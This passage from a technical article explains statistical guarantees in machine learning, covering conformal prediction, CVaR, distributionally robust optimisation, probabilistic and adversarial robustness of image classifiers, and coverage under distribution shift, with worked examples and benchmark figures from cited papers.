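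The extra confidence also requires more data before the method gives any useful answer. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the smallest calibration set that yields a finite threshold at 95% confidence. The table compares its figures with the minimum for a marginal guarantee, which follows from the formula for k.

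| Error target | Marginal guarantee | Calibration-conditional, exact binomial | Calibration-conditional, Hoeffding bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 | 170 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 | 639 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 15,178 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 | 1,499,866 |

The figure of 29 is easy to check. The most cautious finite threshold is the largest calibration score, and it gives less than 90% coverage only if all 29 scores fall among the lowest 90% of the population, which has probability 0.9²⁹, or about 4.7%. Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on averages, doesn't account for the low variance of rare errors, so it requires far more data when the error target is small. Both columns give the same guarantee, and the exact calculation is almost instant on a computer, so there is little reason to use Hoeffding's inequality here.

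A calibration-conditional guarantee also implies a marginal one, but at a lower coverage level. Long and colleagues show that 90% coverage with 95% confidence guarantees an average of at least 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5%, since the guarantee doesn't limit how bad the remaining 5% of calibration sets can be. The converse is false, as Angelopoulos and colleagues prove in their textbook with an artificial score for full conformal prediction. The method keeps its 90% marginal coverage, but as the data grow, the probability of drawing a dataset after which nearly every future prediction set misses the right answer approaches 10%. Split conformal prediction can't fail this way on independent data, but the Beta calculation no longer applies when the data are only exchangeable.

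### Why no method can promise coverage for each input

Neither guarantee specifies the coverage for a particular person or photograph. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who tells each patient how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. Intervals with 95% marginal coverage could be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they are right often enough for older patients. A patient would prefer input-conditional coverage, which means a 95% chance that the interval is right given that patient's own age, history and symptoms.

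Barber and colleagues credit Vovk in 2012 and Lei and Wasserman in 2014 with proving that this is impossible. When inputs vary continuously, as exact measurements do, any method that guarantees such coverage for every possible distribution must return intervals of infinite expected length. This is because a new patient's exact combination of measurements has almost certainly never occurred in the data. The doctor can't rule out that people with those exact measurements respond completely differently, no matter how many other patients the doctor has seen.

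The proof of this in Angelopoulos and colleagues' textbook starts with any input x and any answer y, however absurd. It changes the true distribution very slightly, so that one case in a million is exactly the pair (x, y) and the rest are as before. Under the changed distribution, the answer at x is always y, because the exact input x otherwise never occurs. A method with 90% coverage at every input must therefore include y in its set for x at least 90% of the time. But a sample of 99 cases will contain the added pair with a probability of only about 1 in 10,000, so the data will almost always look the same as before. So the method must include y almost as often under the original distribution, and the difference shrinks to zero as the added pair is made rarer.

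The same argument applies to every y, so the set must include a fall in blood pressure of 10,000 points at least 90% of the time, just as it must include a fall of 10 points. The method can do no better than to return every possible answer 90% of the time and nothing otherwise, which meets the guarantee without using the data.

The theorem also shows that if a method's guarantee holds for all distributions, its intervals are uninformative for every distribution with continuous inputs, even well-behaved ones. Avoiding this requires an assumption about the distribution, for example that similar patients respond similarly. Under such smoothness assumptions, methods exist whose coverage approaches the target at each input as the data grow. The guarantee then depends on the assumption, which a finite sample can't fully check.

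### Coverage for groups

Coverage within each large group is a more realistic goal than coverage for each single input. A marginal guarantee can hold even when coverage is poor in one of these groups, as with the night photographs earlier. If a system's sets cover the right answer for 95% of a majority that is nine tenths of the population, but for only 45% of the minority, overall coverage is still 90%. More calibration data from the same population would only confirm the 90% figure.

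A group can also be defined by the classifier's output, such as the number of labels in its prediction set. Suppose half of a classifier's prediction sets contain two labels and always include the correct one, while the other half contain a single label that is correct 80% of the time. Overall coverage is again 90%, but a user who acts only on the single-label sets, because they seem more certain, will be wrong one time in five.

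To guarantee coverage within groups that are known in advance and don't overlap, Angelopoulos and colleagues compute a separate threshold from each group's own calibration scores, and the rank argument then applies within each group. With few calibration cases, however, a group's coverage varies widely from one calibration set to another. If the minority contributes 10 of 99 calibration cases, its threshold is the largest of its 10 scores, and its coverage averages 10/11, or 91%, with a standard deviation of about 8 points. To get the 3-point standard deviation that the whole population had, the minority needs 99 calibration cases of its own, or about 990 in total if it contributes a tenth of them.

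Coverage is much harder to guarantee for groups that aren't specified in advance. Barber and colleagues asked for coverage in every group that makes up at least a certain share of the population, such as a tenth. A crude way to get 90% coverage in each of these groups is to keep the overall error to 1%. Even if every error fell within one tenth of the population, that group's error would be 10%. But this means using 99% prediction sets for everyone, and with 99 calibration cases the threshold would be the largest calibration score. Barber and colleagues' main theorem shows that if the groups can have any shape, no method can produce substantially shorter intervals.

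Most of those groups are of no interest because they are arbitrary collections of people with nothing in common. Barber and colleagues therefore restrict the guarantee to simpler families of groups, such as all patients within some distance of a given patient, and adapt split conformal prediction to meet it. The richer the family, the harder the guarantee is to meet. For a hospital, coverage for ten age bands is much easier to achieve than coverage for every combination of age, sex, history and symptoms.

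Recent work has stayed within these limits. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) notes that conditional guarantees remain difficult even for relaxed targets, and Long and colleagues say that meaningful guarantees are available only for suitably restricted families of groups. There has been some progress on overlapping groups. A person can belong to one group by race and another by sex, so separate thresholds would give that person two different prediction sets. Angelopoulos uses his stability method to remove bias from predictions of reoffending across overlapping race and sex groups. The guarantee covers the average prediction error within each group, with an allowance for instability, so it does not bound the error for a particular defendant. The less computationally demanding robustness check that Zargarbashi and colleagues propose also has no guarantee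 for any particular class or subpopulation.

### Calibrated probabilities and generalisation bounds

Calibration also describes a model's errors on average, over all the cases given the same probability. A calibrated model is right on 80% of the cases to which it assigns a probability of 80%. A model that is right on 90% of photographs and reports 90% confidence on each is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone find the errors.

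A generalisation bound limits a model's expected error to its error on the training data plus an allowance for having chosen the model to fit those data. If the training procedure chose from a million possible models using 10,000 independent cases, a standard calculation with 95% confidence gives an allowance of about 2.9 percentage points. The allowance grows with the number of possible models. For a network with a million 32-bit parameters, the same calculation gives more than 3,000 points, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 100%. Sharper bounds exist, but a held-out test set avoids the problem because the model is fixed before it is tested.

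An uncertainty score alone guarantees nothing about a model's error rate. A model can report 99% confidence on photographs that it gets wrong half the time, and detecting this requires labelled cases. Split conformal prediction can still use such a score, because its proof relies only on how the new case ranks among labelled calibration cases, not on whether the reported confidence is accurate. When the model is confidently wrong about a calibration case, it gives the correct answer a low probability, so that answer has a high nonconformity score. Enough such cases raise the threshold, and the prediction sets grow until they contain the correct answer in 90% of cases on average.

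## Guarantees between the average and the worst case

If no loss in a population exceeds 5, the average loss can't exceed 5 either. A worst-case bound implies the same bound on the average, as long as both concern the same loss and the same cases. Real guarantees often concern different losses or different cases. A certificate limits changes in a model's answer but doesn't limit its errors, and certificates for 1,000 test photographs don't cover the photographs that arrive next year. Robust error does limit expected error, so model B's robust error of 25% in the first example was also an upper bound on its expected error, which was 10%.

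An average loss limits how many cases can have a high loss. By Markov's inequality, if losses are never negative, the share of cases with a loss of t or more is at most the mean loss divided by t. With a mean loss of 0.59, at most 1.18% of cases can have a loss of 50 or more. But the mean doesn't limit how bad a single case can be. The mean is 0.59 if one case in 100 has a loss of 59 and the rest have none, but also if one case in a million has a loss of 590,000 and the rest have none.

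The mean loss bounds the largest loss only if no case is too rare. With 100 equally likely cases, no loss can exceed 100 times the mean. But any exact photograph has a probability of practically zero, so the mean gives no useful bound on the largest loss over photographs.

Randomised smoothing avoids the problem by changing the model. It estimates the average share of noisy copies of an input that the network assigns to the winning class, and turns that share into a guarantee for every alteration within a radius. The radius is small compared with the noise. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, note that Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ almost always moves an input with d values a distance of about σ√d. For a CIFAR-10 photograph, which has 3,072 values, that is about 55σ. If the network gives 99% of the noisy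 copies the same class, the guarantee covers alterations up to 2.33σ, about a twenty-fourth of that distance.

### The mean of the worst cases

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean loss over the worst fraction β of cases, for a chosen β, so it lies between the mean loss and the maximum loss. Suppose a model has a loss of 0 on 90 of 100 equally likely cases, 1 on nine, and 50 on one.

| Cases in the average | Mean loss |
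|---|---|
| All 100 | 0.59 |
| Worst 50 | 1.18 |
| Worst 10 | 5.9 |
| Worst 5 | 10.8 |
| Worst 1 | 50 |

The worst ten cases have a total loss of 9 + 50 = 59, so their mean loss is 5.9. CVaR equals the ordinary mean at β = 1 and approaches the maximum loss as β approaches 0.

A related quantity, value at risk, is the smallest loss that at most a share β of cases exceed. Only ten of the 100 cases have a loss above 0, so the value at risk for the worst tenth is 0, and it would still be 0 if the loss of 50 were 5,000. Some papers, including *Risk-Aware Distributed Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), define CVaR as the mean of all losses at or above the value at risk. This works when losses vary continuously. Here, every loss is at least 0, so this definition would average all 100 cases and give 0.59. The definition by worst fraction is therefore safer for data with many tied losses.

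Nobody needs to sort the losses to compute CVaR. It is the smallest value, over all thresholds a, of

a + E[ max(0, L − a) ] / β

With a = 1, only the loss of 50 exceeds the threshold, by 49, so the formula gives 1 + 0.49/0.1 = 5.9. Any other threshold gives at least 5.9. Because the formula is an ordinary average once a is fixed, standard training methods can minimise it.

For losses that are never negative, CVaR is at most the mean divided by β. The example reaches this limit because its worst tenth contains all of the loss. Any 0-1 loss also reaches it when the error rate is at most β. For instance, a classifier with an expected error of 2% has a mean loss of 20% over its worst tenth and 100% over its worst fiftieth. In these cases CVaR is the expected error divided by β, so it adds information only when some mistakes have a higher loss than others.

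The figures for small fractions also rest on few cases. If a loss of 50 occurs in 1% of the population, a sample of 100 independent cases has a 37% chance of missing it. The estimated mean of the worst tenth would then be at most 1, although the true value is 5.9. Turning such an estimate into a guarantee requires a confidence bound, as it does for an ordinary test score, and usually a known upper limit on the loss.

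### A tail average as a worst case over distributions

CVaR is also the answer to a worst-case question. Suppose an adversary can't alter any case but can change how often each one occurs. The adversary multiplies each case's probability by a weight w, and the probabilities must still add up to 1. Then

CVaR = max of E[ w × L ], over all weights with 0 ≤ w ≤ 1/β and E[w] = 1

*Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs* (2021) describes the limit on w as a cap on how much any outcome's probability can rise. For the worst tenth, the cap is a factor of ten. Each case in the example starts with a probability of 1%, so the adversary can raise the ten worst to 10% each, leaving none for the other cases. The expected loss becomes 9 × 10% × 1 + 10% × 50 = 5.9. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026) gives the same solution for continuous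 outcomes, with a weight of 1/β on the worst tail and zero elsewhere.

A bound on this tail average therefore holds for every distribution in an ambiguity set. *Learning Optimal Distributionally Robust Individualized Treatment Rules* (2020) uses such a bound to choose medical treatments. The bound also covers every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population, including groups that nobody has thought of. The photograph classifier with a 4% expected error had a 31% error on night scenes, which were a tenth of its inputs. Its CVaR for the worst tenth is 40%, which rules out a higher error on night scenes even if nobody had thought to check them. The crude method of covering every large group by setting a 1% error target for the whole population relied on the same calculation.

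The adversary can only reweight cases that already occur, so it cannot add night photographs to a population that has none. Other ambiguity sets, such as Wasserstein and Lévy-Prokhorov sets, also let the adversary change the inputs.

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) chooses a model by its worst expected loss over such a set. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, show that for small sets, this worst case is approximately

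mean loss + g(ε) × sensitivity

Here ε is the size of the set, g is a function that depends on the type of set, and sensitivity is the rate at which the expected loss rises as the distribution moves in the worst direction. The sensitivity always measures how spread out the losses are. If the set limits a smooth measure of how far the weights differ from 1, the sensitivity is the standard deviation of the losses. If the set allows a share ε of the probability to move from any cases to any others, the sensitivity is the difference between the largest and smallest losses.

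In the example, the model's losses have a standard deviation of about 4.97 and a range of 50. A steady model with a loss of 0.8 on every case has a higher mean than the first model's 0.59, but no sensitivity. If 0.42% of the probability can move, the adversary can add 0.0042 × 50 = 0.21 to the first model's mean, and the two models tie. With any larger set of this kind, the steady model is better under DRO. The formula fails for large sets, since moving all the probability would give 0.59 + 50 = 50.59, more than the largest loss.

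The choice of set thus determines the penalty. A penalty on the range depends only on the largest and smallest losses, while a penalty on the standard deviation depends on all of them. Gotoh and colleagues recommend plotting mean loss against sensitivity for sets of different sizes, to see how much the mean loss rises as sensitivity falls. They warn that a DRO solution need not have a lower average loss on new data, and that any improvement is likely to be small.

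### The cautious choice and the least favourable prior

In DRO, the worst case is an average under some distribution. Abraham Wald's minimax result similarly connects the worst case to an average for choices between actions. Suppose the world is in one of two states, and the table gives the loss from each of two actions in each state.

| | State one | State two | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action a | 0 | 10 | 10 |
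| Action b | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Someone who wants to minimise the largest loss chooses b. Minimising the expected loss requires a probability p for state two. Action a then has an expected loss of 10p, while b's is 4 for every p. The two are equal at p = 0.4, and the cautious choice b also has the lower expected loss when p is above 0.4.

A least favourable prior is a probability assignment that makes the best achievable expected loss as high as possible. In this table, the best achievable expected loss is the smaller of 10p and 4. It peaks at 4, so every p from 0.4 upwards is least favourable. This peak equals the smallest achievable maximum loss.

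By the minimax result, these two numbers are always equal for a finite table if the decision maker may choose at random, but they can differ otherwise. If b instead loses 10 in state one and 0 in state two, both actions have a largest loss of 10. Choosing between them with a fair coin gives an expected loss of 5 in either state, which is also the lowest achievable expected loss when the states are equally likely.

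The action with the best worst-case guarantee is also the best in expected loss under a pessimistic prior, called the least favourable prior. But this prior depends only on the losses in the table, not on evidence about the world. If a's loss in state two were 100 instead of 10, the threshold would fall from 40% to 4%, even though state two would be no more or less likely.

Suppose records show that state two occurs 1% of the time. Action a then has an expected loss of 0.1, while action b has an expected loss of 4. An expected-loss guarantee can use those records, but it fails if they are wrong. Action b's guarantee of 4 does not need the records, but they cannot improve it. CVaR's weights have the same limitation because they depend on where a model's losses are high, so a different model would get different weights from the same data.

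### Tolerating a few bad perturbations

A guarantee can also average over altered versions of a single input. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* relaxes the worst-case requirement by tolerating errors on a share ρ of random perturbations. It bounds the value at risk, which is the loss that only the worst ρ of perturbations exceed. Because value at risk is hard to minimise directly, the training method minimises conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is never lower. For each training image, it draws random perturbations, estimates the value at risk, and updates the network using only the losses above that estimate. With 100 draws and ρ at 5%, about five perturbations per image contribute to each update.

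The paper's theory helps to explain why this is so much easier than resisting every perturbation. It covers two classes whose inputs form round Gaussian clouds, with perturbations of limited ℓ2 length. If the classes are equally common and their centres are four standard deviations apart, the best boundary lies halfway between the clouds and misclassifies 2.3% of inputs. An adversary that can perturb each input by up to one standard deviation moves it straight towards the boundary, which raises the error to 15.9%.

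A random perturbation moves a point mostly parallel to the decision boundary. In 3,072 dimensions, only about 1% of perturbations bring a point closer to the boundary by more than 0.042 standard deviations. With ρ at 1%, the error is about 2.5%, barely above the ordinary 2.3%. The paper proves that for any ρ above zero, this gap shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the dimension. At ρ = 0, the gap doesn't shrink. Tolerating even a tiny share of failures makes the problem almost as easy as ordinary classification, but the tolerated failures include the perturbations that an adversary would choose.

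When nobody controls the noise, the share of harmful alterations still matters. Han and colleagues compare two inputs, one where the model answers correctly on 99% of the neighbourhood and one where it does so on only 1%. Both fail a worst-case test, even though ordinary camera noise would rarely cause an error on the first and would nearly always cause one on the second. Han and colleagues call the average and worst-case measures complementary, and recommend the average for understanding and debugging a model and the worst case for security.

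The original definition is flawed because it ignores the model's answer on the unaltered input, as Bungert, García Trillos and colleagues (2023) point out in *It Begins with a Boundary*. If the model misreads a photograph but gets 99.5% of its noisy copies right, the photograph counts as safe at ρ = 1%. They construct a classifier that misclassifies one of two data points and still achieves a perfect score. As a result, changing ρ doesn't necessarily lead from ordinary training to worst-case training, as it was meant to. Their corrected definition counts a failure if the model gets either the original input or too many of its perturbed copies wrong. Like robust error, the corrected error equals the ordinary error plus a penalty for correct answers too close to the decision boundary.

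Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, object to the tolerance itself. Someone has to justify the choice of ρ, and no finite number of random perturbations can show with certainty whether an input meets it. The tester must therefore choose a confidence level as well. For one input, 299 random perturbations without an error give 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of perturbations cause one. Mu and Lim find this probability of a probability confusing, but the guarantee is still usable if the noise in deployment follows the distribution that the tester sampled from.

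A different approach allows a model to fail on a small share of inputs but requires every perturbation of the rest to be harmless. In *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025) seek this guarantee for inputs on which the model is confident and perturbations within a given radius. They draw random inputs and measure the model's confidence on each one and its distance to the nearest harmful perturbation. If the sample contains no confident input with a harmful perturbation within the radius, such inputs are probably rare in the population.

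For a single radius and model confidence level, 299 inputs would be enough to show with 95% confidence that confident but fragile inputs make up less than 1% of the population. Covering every combination of radius and confidence level at once requires about 6,300 inputs, regardless of the size of the images or the network. The 1% is a share of all inputs, so if the model is confident on only half of them, the bound on the fragile share of confident inputs is 2%. If the distances come from an attack instead of an exact verifier, the guarantee covers only the adversarial examples that this attack can find.

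### What robustness training costs in accuracy

In the example with two equally common clouds, the same boundary minimizes both ordinary and robust error, so robustness does not reduce accuracy. This changes if one class is rarer, for example if only one input in ten belongs to the positive class.

| | Ordinary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary with the lowest ordinary error | 1.2% | 8.7% |
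| Boundary with the lowest robust error | 1.9% | 7.0% |

An adversary makes each input weaker evidence of its class, so the robust classifier relies more on the fact that most inputs are negative. It moves its boundary closer to the positive inputs, so it classifies more negative inputs correctly under attack but misclassifies more unaltered positive ones. This tradeoff between robustness and accuracy on unaltered inputs remains even with unlimited data and perfect training.

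For neural networks, the measured drop in accuracy is much larger. The standard way to make them robust is adversarial training, which searches for a damaging alteration of each training image and trains on the result. Its best-known version searches by projected gradient descent (PGD), a series of small steps that each increase the loss. On CIFAR-10, *Probabilistically Robust Learning* reports that PGD training lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 94.38% to 84.38%, while the paper's own method lowered it only to 93.82%.

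That method also did best against random changes of up to 8/255 in each colour value. On 88.55% of test images, its network classified the image correctly under at least 99% of random changes. The paper claims a lead of more than six points over every other method, but its table lists the runner-up at 82.90%, which makes the lead 5.65 points. Against a PGD attack with the same limit, the network's accuracy was 0.71%, compared with 47.07% for the PGD-trained network. Nearly every image therefore had some change within the limit that caused an error, although random sampling rarely produced one.

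*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a broader comparison of 229 models on seven datasets and ten network architectures. It concludes that adversarial training usually improves resistance to random noise more than methods designed for that purpose. The table gives its CIFAR-10 results for one network type and changes of about the same size. The last column is the accuracy on unaltered images multiplied by the share of correct answers that withstand at least 99% of random changes.

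| Training method | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under the strongest attack tested | Share of correct answers that are stable | Correct and stable, share of all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0% | 89.8% | 85.2% |
| Random noise | 94.2% | 0% | 94.9% | 89.4% |
| CVaR | 89.9% | 0% | 92.6% | 83.2% |
| PGD | 83.8% | 46.3% | 98.0% | 82.2% |
| KL-PGD, a variant of PGD | 87.6% | 44.8% | 98.1% | 85.9% |
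| AT-PR, a hybrid | 86.4% | 44.0% | 98.2% | 84.8% |

*PRBench* ranks methods by the share of correct answers that are stable, which leaves out images that the model gets wrong. By that measure, a model that got only one image right could score 100%. If errors count as failures, the ranking changes, with training on random noise first and PGD training last, behind ordinary training. PGD training makes correct answers more stable, but at this noise level it loses more correct answers than it stabilises.

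Adversarial training does perform better against random changes of about four times the training radius. The PGD-trained network's correct answers withstood an average of 94.9% of these changes, compared with 70.5% for the noise-trained network. Multiplied by accuracy, these figures become 79.5% and 66.4%. The conclusion in *PRBench* therefore holds for noise well beyond the training radius, even when errors are counted.

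CVaR training also did worse in the benchmark than in the original paper. It lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 4.9 points, compared with 0.6 in the paper, though the settings differed. Despite the paper's claim that CVaR training needs much less computation than adversarial training, each pass through the data took 61 seconds, compared with 30 for PGD training. The CVaR-trained network kept 33% accuracy under a PGD attack but none under another attack, so the 33% mainly reflected the weakness of the PGD attack. The PGD-trained network's robustness carried over only partly to new data, as its accuracy under attack was 25 points higher on training images than on test images.

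*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) starts from a lower bound on the share of random perturbations that a model withstands. The paper states the bound in terms of the divergence between two distributions, but the terms cancel, leaving Markov's inequality for the average loss under noise. The loss is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. When the model is wrong, this probability is at most one half, so the loss is at least 0.69. If the average loss over noisy copies of an input is 0.07, the model can misclassify at most about 10% of them.

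Minimising that average directly would amount to training on random noise. The practical method instead trains on deliberately damaging alterations and gives slightly less weight to the most extreme ones. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy on unaltered images fell from 93.75% to 82.44%, close to the 82.00% reached by PGD training. The new method withstood 80.62% of random perturbations at the heaviest noise level tested, compared with 77.03% for PGD training. At the lightest level, the two differed by 0.3 points. Under a PGD attack, the new method's accuracy was 32.53%, compared with 45.80% for PGD training. It therefore gave up 13 points of accuracy under attack for less than four points of resistance to heavy noise, a trade that makes sense only where heavy noise is common and attacks are unlikely.

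## What a change in the data distribution does to each guarantee

Distribution shift can come from noise that is heavier in use than in the calibration data, or from a new hospital, camera or season. Any of these can invalidate an expected-error guarantee, but the certificate for a particular input stays true. Several methods extend expected-error guarantees to shifted data, though each needs some information about the shift.

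### What breaks and what survives

The proof for split conformal prediction requires the new score to be equally likely to take any rank among the calibration scores. Suppose a clinic calibrates on 99 well-lit images and then receives badly lit ones, for which the model gives the correct answer a lower probability. The new scores are then more likely to rank near the top. If every new score were higher than all 99 calibration scores, the prediction sets would miss every correct answer, even though the clinic had followed the procedure.

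A shift matters only if it changes the scores. Long and colleagues show this with nuScenes, a dataset of recorded traffic. Their model predicts that each vehicle will keep its speed and direction, and the score is the distance between the vehicle's predicted and actual positions six seconds later. When they calibrated in Boston and tested in Singapore, the 90th percentile of the error barely changed, from 23.9 to 23.7 metres. It rose from 20.2 to 29.7 metres when they calibrated on vehicles driving straight and tested on turning ones, and sets built for 90% coverage covered only 66.9% of the turning vehicles.

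A certificate doesn't depend on the data distribution, so if a classifier's answer is certified to stay the same within a radius of 0.64 around a photograph, that remains true however rare such photographs become. But the share of inputs that receive a certificate can fall. Suppose a certifier succeeds on 80% of daylight photographs and 30% of night ones. It certifies 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 30% = 75% of all photographs when 10% are night scenes, but only 55% when half are.

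Users can detect this drop without labels, because certifying a photograph requires only the photograph and the network. Checking certified accuracy does require labels, and figures for certified accuracy or robust error measured before a shift may not hold after it.

### Reweighting the calibration cases

Under covariate shift, users who know how the mix of inputs has changed can keep their old calibration cases by using weighted conformal prediction. This method counts each calibration score in proportion to its input's likelihood ratio, which is the input's probability in the new setting divided by its probability in the calibration data.

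Suppose 10 of 99 calibration photographs show night scenes, and night scenes are about to rise from 10% to 50% of all photographs. Each photograph is weighted by the new share of its scene type divided by the old share. The weight is 0.5/0.1 = 5 for a night photograph and 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for a daylight one, so each night photograph counts nine times as much. The ten night photographs carry about half the total weight. The weighted sample is about as informative as 36 equally weighted photographs, by the standard formula for effective sample size.

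The method also gives the new case its own weight and an infinite score, which replaces the "+ 1" in the ordinary formula. Large ratios can therefore make prediction sets much larger. If night scenes rise from 1% to 50% of the data, each one has a ratio of 50. If only one of the 99 photographs shows a night scene, a new night photograph would carry a third of the total weight. Since this is more than the 10% error target, the threshold is infinite and the prediction set contains every label.

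The guarantee also depends on accurate ratios. Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025) note in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* that these may be hard to estimate. For photographs, estimating them would mean comparing probabilities across thousands of pixel values. But if the distribution of photographs within each group stays the same, knowing the share of night scenes is enough.

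### Covering a set of possible shifts

Users who don't know the new distribution can instead ask for coverage under every distribution in an ambiguity set. *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) gives a method for sets based on an f-divergence, which measures how far likelihood ratios are from 1. The method achieves almost exactly the right coverage for any test distribution in the set, assuming only that the training data are exchangeable.

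The simplest assumption is a limit on the ratio of each case's new probability to its old one, as in the reweighting behind conditional value at risk. If no case can become more than twice as common, a 5% error rate can rise to at most 10%. A user who wants 90% coverage after such a shift can therefore calibrate for 95%.

Aolaritei and colleagues use Lévy-Prokhorov sets, which allow cases to change as well as become more or less common. For a tolerance ε, the Lévy-Prokhorov distance between two distributions is the smallest share of probability that must move by more than ε to turn one into the other. The ambiguity set contains every distribution for which this share is at most ρ. An adversary can therefore move every case by up to ε and a share ρ of the cases anywhere. No case can move further than ε if ρ = 0. If ε = 0, only a share ρ can move at all, so the set is defined by a limit on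 the total variation distance.

For thresholds, the worst case has an exact solution. To keep coverage at 1 − α, the threshold must be

(the 1 − α + ρ quantile of the calibration distribution) + ε

Suppose the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the 90% threshold is 0.90. The adversary may move 3% of the scores anywhere and the rest by up to 0.02. If it raises every score by 0.02, only scores that started below 0.88 stay under the threshold, so coverage falls to 88%. Moving 3% of the scores from below the threshold to above it then lowers coverage to 85%. The corrected threshold is 0.93 + 0.02 = 0.95, which covers 93% of the scores after the first move and 90% after the second.

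Running split conformal prediction with a 7% error target and then adding 0.02 to the selected score gives the same result. With 99 calibration cases, the selected score is the 93rd smallest. For 95% confidence that the guarantee holds for the calibration data actually drawn, the exact binomial rule selects the 97th smallest. If ρ is 10% or more, no finite threshold works, because the adversary can move a tenth of the scores above any threshold.

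The correction uses distances between scores, but users are more likely to know how far the inputs might change. Aolaritei and colleagues relate input distances to score distances through a Lipschitz constant, which is also used to compute certified radii. If the score's constant is k, a limit of ε on the data becomes a limit of kε on the scores, and the share ρ stays the same. *When Environments Shift* (2026) applies the corrected threshold to safe planning.

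### Wasserstein DRO

A Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. The type-1 version takes the average distance moved, and the type-∞ version takes the longest. In Wasserstein DRO, the ambiguity set contains every distribution within distance r of the data.

If the loss has a Lipschitz constant of L, moving the distribution by an average distance r can raise the expected loss by at most L × r. For example, a model with an average loss of 0.20 and L = 2 has an expected loss of at most 0.30 under every distribution within a type-1 Wasserstein distance of 0.05 of the data. The bound requires a loss without jumps, so it does not apply to the 0-or-1 loss, where an arbitrarily small change at the decision boundary can turn a right answer into an error. Long and colleagues cite work showing that several standard methods are forms of Wasserstein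 DRO, including the lasso, which penalises large coefficients in a linear model.

Even without a shift, the radius often has to cover sampling error. One approach is to make the set large enough to contain the true distribution with high confidence. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, explain that when the data have more than two dimensions, this radius shrinks only in proportion to n^(−1/d), where n is the number of cases and d the number of dimensions. With ten dimensions, halving the radius takes about 1,000 times as many cases. Later work avoids this by assuming a simpler model or by not requiring the set to contain the whole true distribution.

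### Raising the quantile level or the quantile value

Thresholds avoid the problem because scores are one-dimensional. Long and colleagues use this to compare conformal prediction and Wasserstein DRO directly. Both methods set a threshold from the calibration scores, and it must be higher than the 90% quantile of those scores because a finite sample may understate the true quantile.

Conformal prediction raises the quantile level, for example from the 90% to the 92% quantile of the calibration scores. DRO keeps the 90% quantile and adds a type-∞ radius to its value. Both then give the same calibration-conditional guarantee.

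They need different assumptions to choose the correction. The conformal correction depends only on the number of calibration cases, the target and the confidence, so it works for any distribution. The certified DRO radius in the paper is

r = (1/m) × √( ln(2/β) / (2K) )

where K is the number of calibration cases, 1 − β is the confidence, and m is the lowest density of the scores anywhere in their range. The range must be bounded and m must be above zero. For scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, m is 1. With 1,000 cases and 95% confidence, the radius is 0.043 and the threshold averages about 0.94. The exact binomial correction gives about 0.92. If the density fell to 0.1 somewhere in the range, the certified radius would be ten times as large, and the threshold would be above every possible score.

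The lowest density is usually unknown, so people tune the radius instead, and the guarantee for the true distribution no longer follows. DRO's threshold does provide an extra guarantee of 90% coverage under every distribution within the chosen radius of the calibration sample, even if the true distribution is not one of them.

Long and colleagues also say that DRO gives a finite threshold for any sample size, while conformal prediction needs at least 29 cases for this target and confidence. But a finite threshold isn't always useful. In their simulation with evenly spread scores and ten calibration cases, the tuned DRO threshold averaged 1.125. No score can exceed 1, so at that threshold the prediction set would contain every answer.

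DRO's other reported advantage is for scores with a long upper tail, where a small increase in the quantile level can raise the threshold a lot. For one such distribution, with a true 90% quantile of 2.30, the conformal threshold with a correction based on Hoeffding's inequality averaged 2.80 with 1,000 cases, and the tuned DRO threshold averaged 2.48. The exact binomial correction would lower the conformal threshold to about 2.5, so most of DRO's advantage here comes from the looseness of Hoeffding's inequality.

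On unshifted ImageNet photographs, Long and colleagues calibrated with 1,000 images and targeted 90% coverage with 90% confidence. Ordinary split conformal prediction averaged 90.1% coverage, but only 54.7% of calibration sets gave at least 90%. The exact binomial correction raised that share to 90.4% and increased the average prediction set size from 1.8 labels to 2.0. DRO with a radius of 0.03 raised the share to 96.5%, but in 6% of trials it pushed the threshold above 1, so every prediction set contained all 1,000 labels.

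### Tests on corrupted photographs

Long and colleagues then tested both approaches under shift on ImageNet-C, which adds artificial corruptions to ImageNet photographs. In each of 200 trials, they calibrated an image classifier on 1,000 clean photographs and tested it on corrupted versions of the other 49,000. They used Gaussian noise, motion blur and fog, each at five levels of severity.

To allow for distribution shift, the Wasserstein methods added 0.008 to the threshold, while the Lévy-Prokhorov methods added 0.002 and raised the quantile level by two percentage points. The table gives the results for the mildest motion blur. Its fourth column is the share of calibration sets that gave at least 90% coverage. For a calibration-conditional method, that share should be at least 90%.

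| Method | Allowance for shift | Average coverage | Calibration sets with at least 90% coverage | Median set size | Trials in which every set held all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | None | 87.4% | 1.5% | 1.8 | 0% |
| Calibration-conditional conformal | Wasserstein | 94.8% | 100% | 4.4 | 3% |
| DRO | Wasserstein | 91.8% | 73.0% | 2.7 | 3.5% |
| Marginal conformal | Lévy-Prokhorov | 90.7% | 74.5% | 2.5 | 0% |
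| Calibration-conditional conformal | Lévy-Prokhorov | 96.0% | 100% | 6.8 | 0% |
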